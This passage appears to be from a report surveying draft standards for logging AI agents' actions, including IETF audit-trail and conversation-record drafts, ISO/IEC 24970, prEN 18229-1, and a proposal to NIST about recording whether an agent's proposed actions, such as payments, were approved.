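- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a "trust level". The summary of the draft doesn't mention approvals. Sharif revised it in August 2026.
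- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, define a format for an agent's sessions and messages. The February version was due to expire on 29 August.
- An audit architecture on the IETF's document site comes closest to recording delegation. Every participant would write its own records, details of the task would travel with each request, and an independent party could keep a further log. The aim is to link what the user intended, who delegated the task, what was authorised and what happened.

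The formal standards are further along, but their contents are harder to check. ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging reached its final-draft stage in late August 2026, and the European logging standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval a month later, but Zhao could not read either one. In the United States, Zhao has asked NIST to add to its draft documentation templates a question about what decides whether an action proposed by the model takes effect. The templates would then have a specific place to record approval settings, though an investigator would still need the log to find out whether anyone had approved a particular payment.
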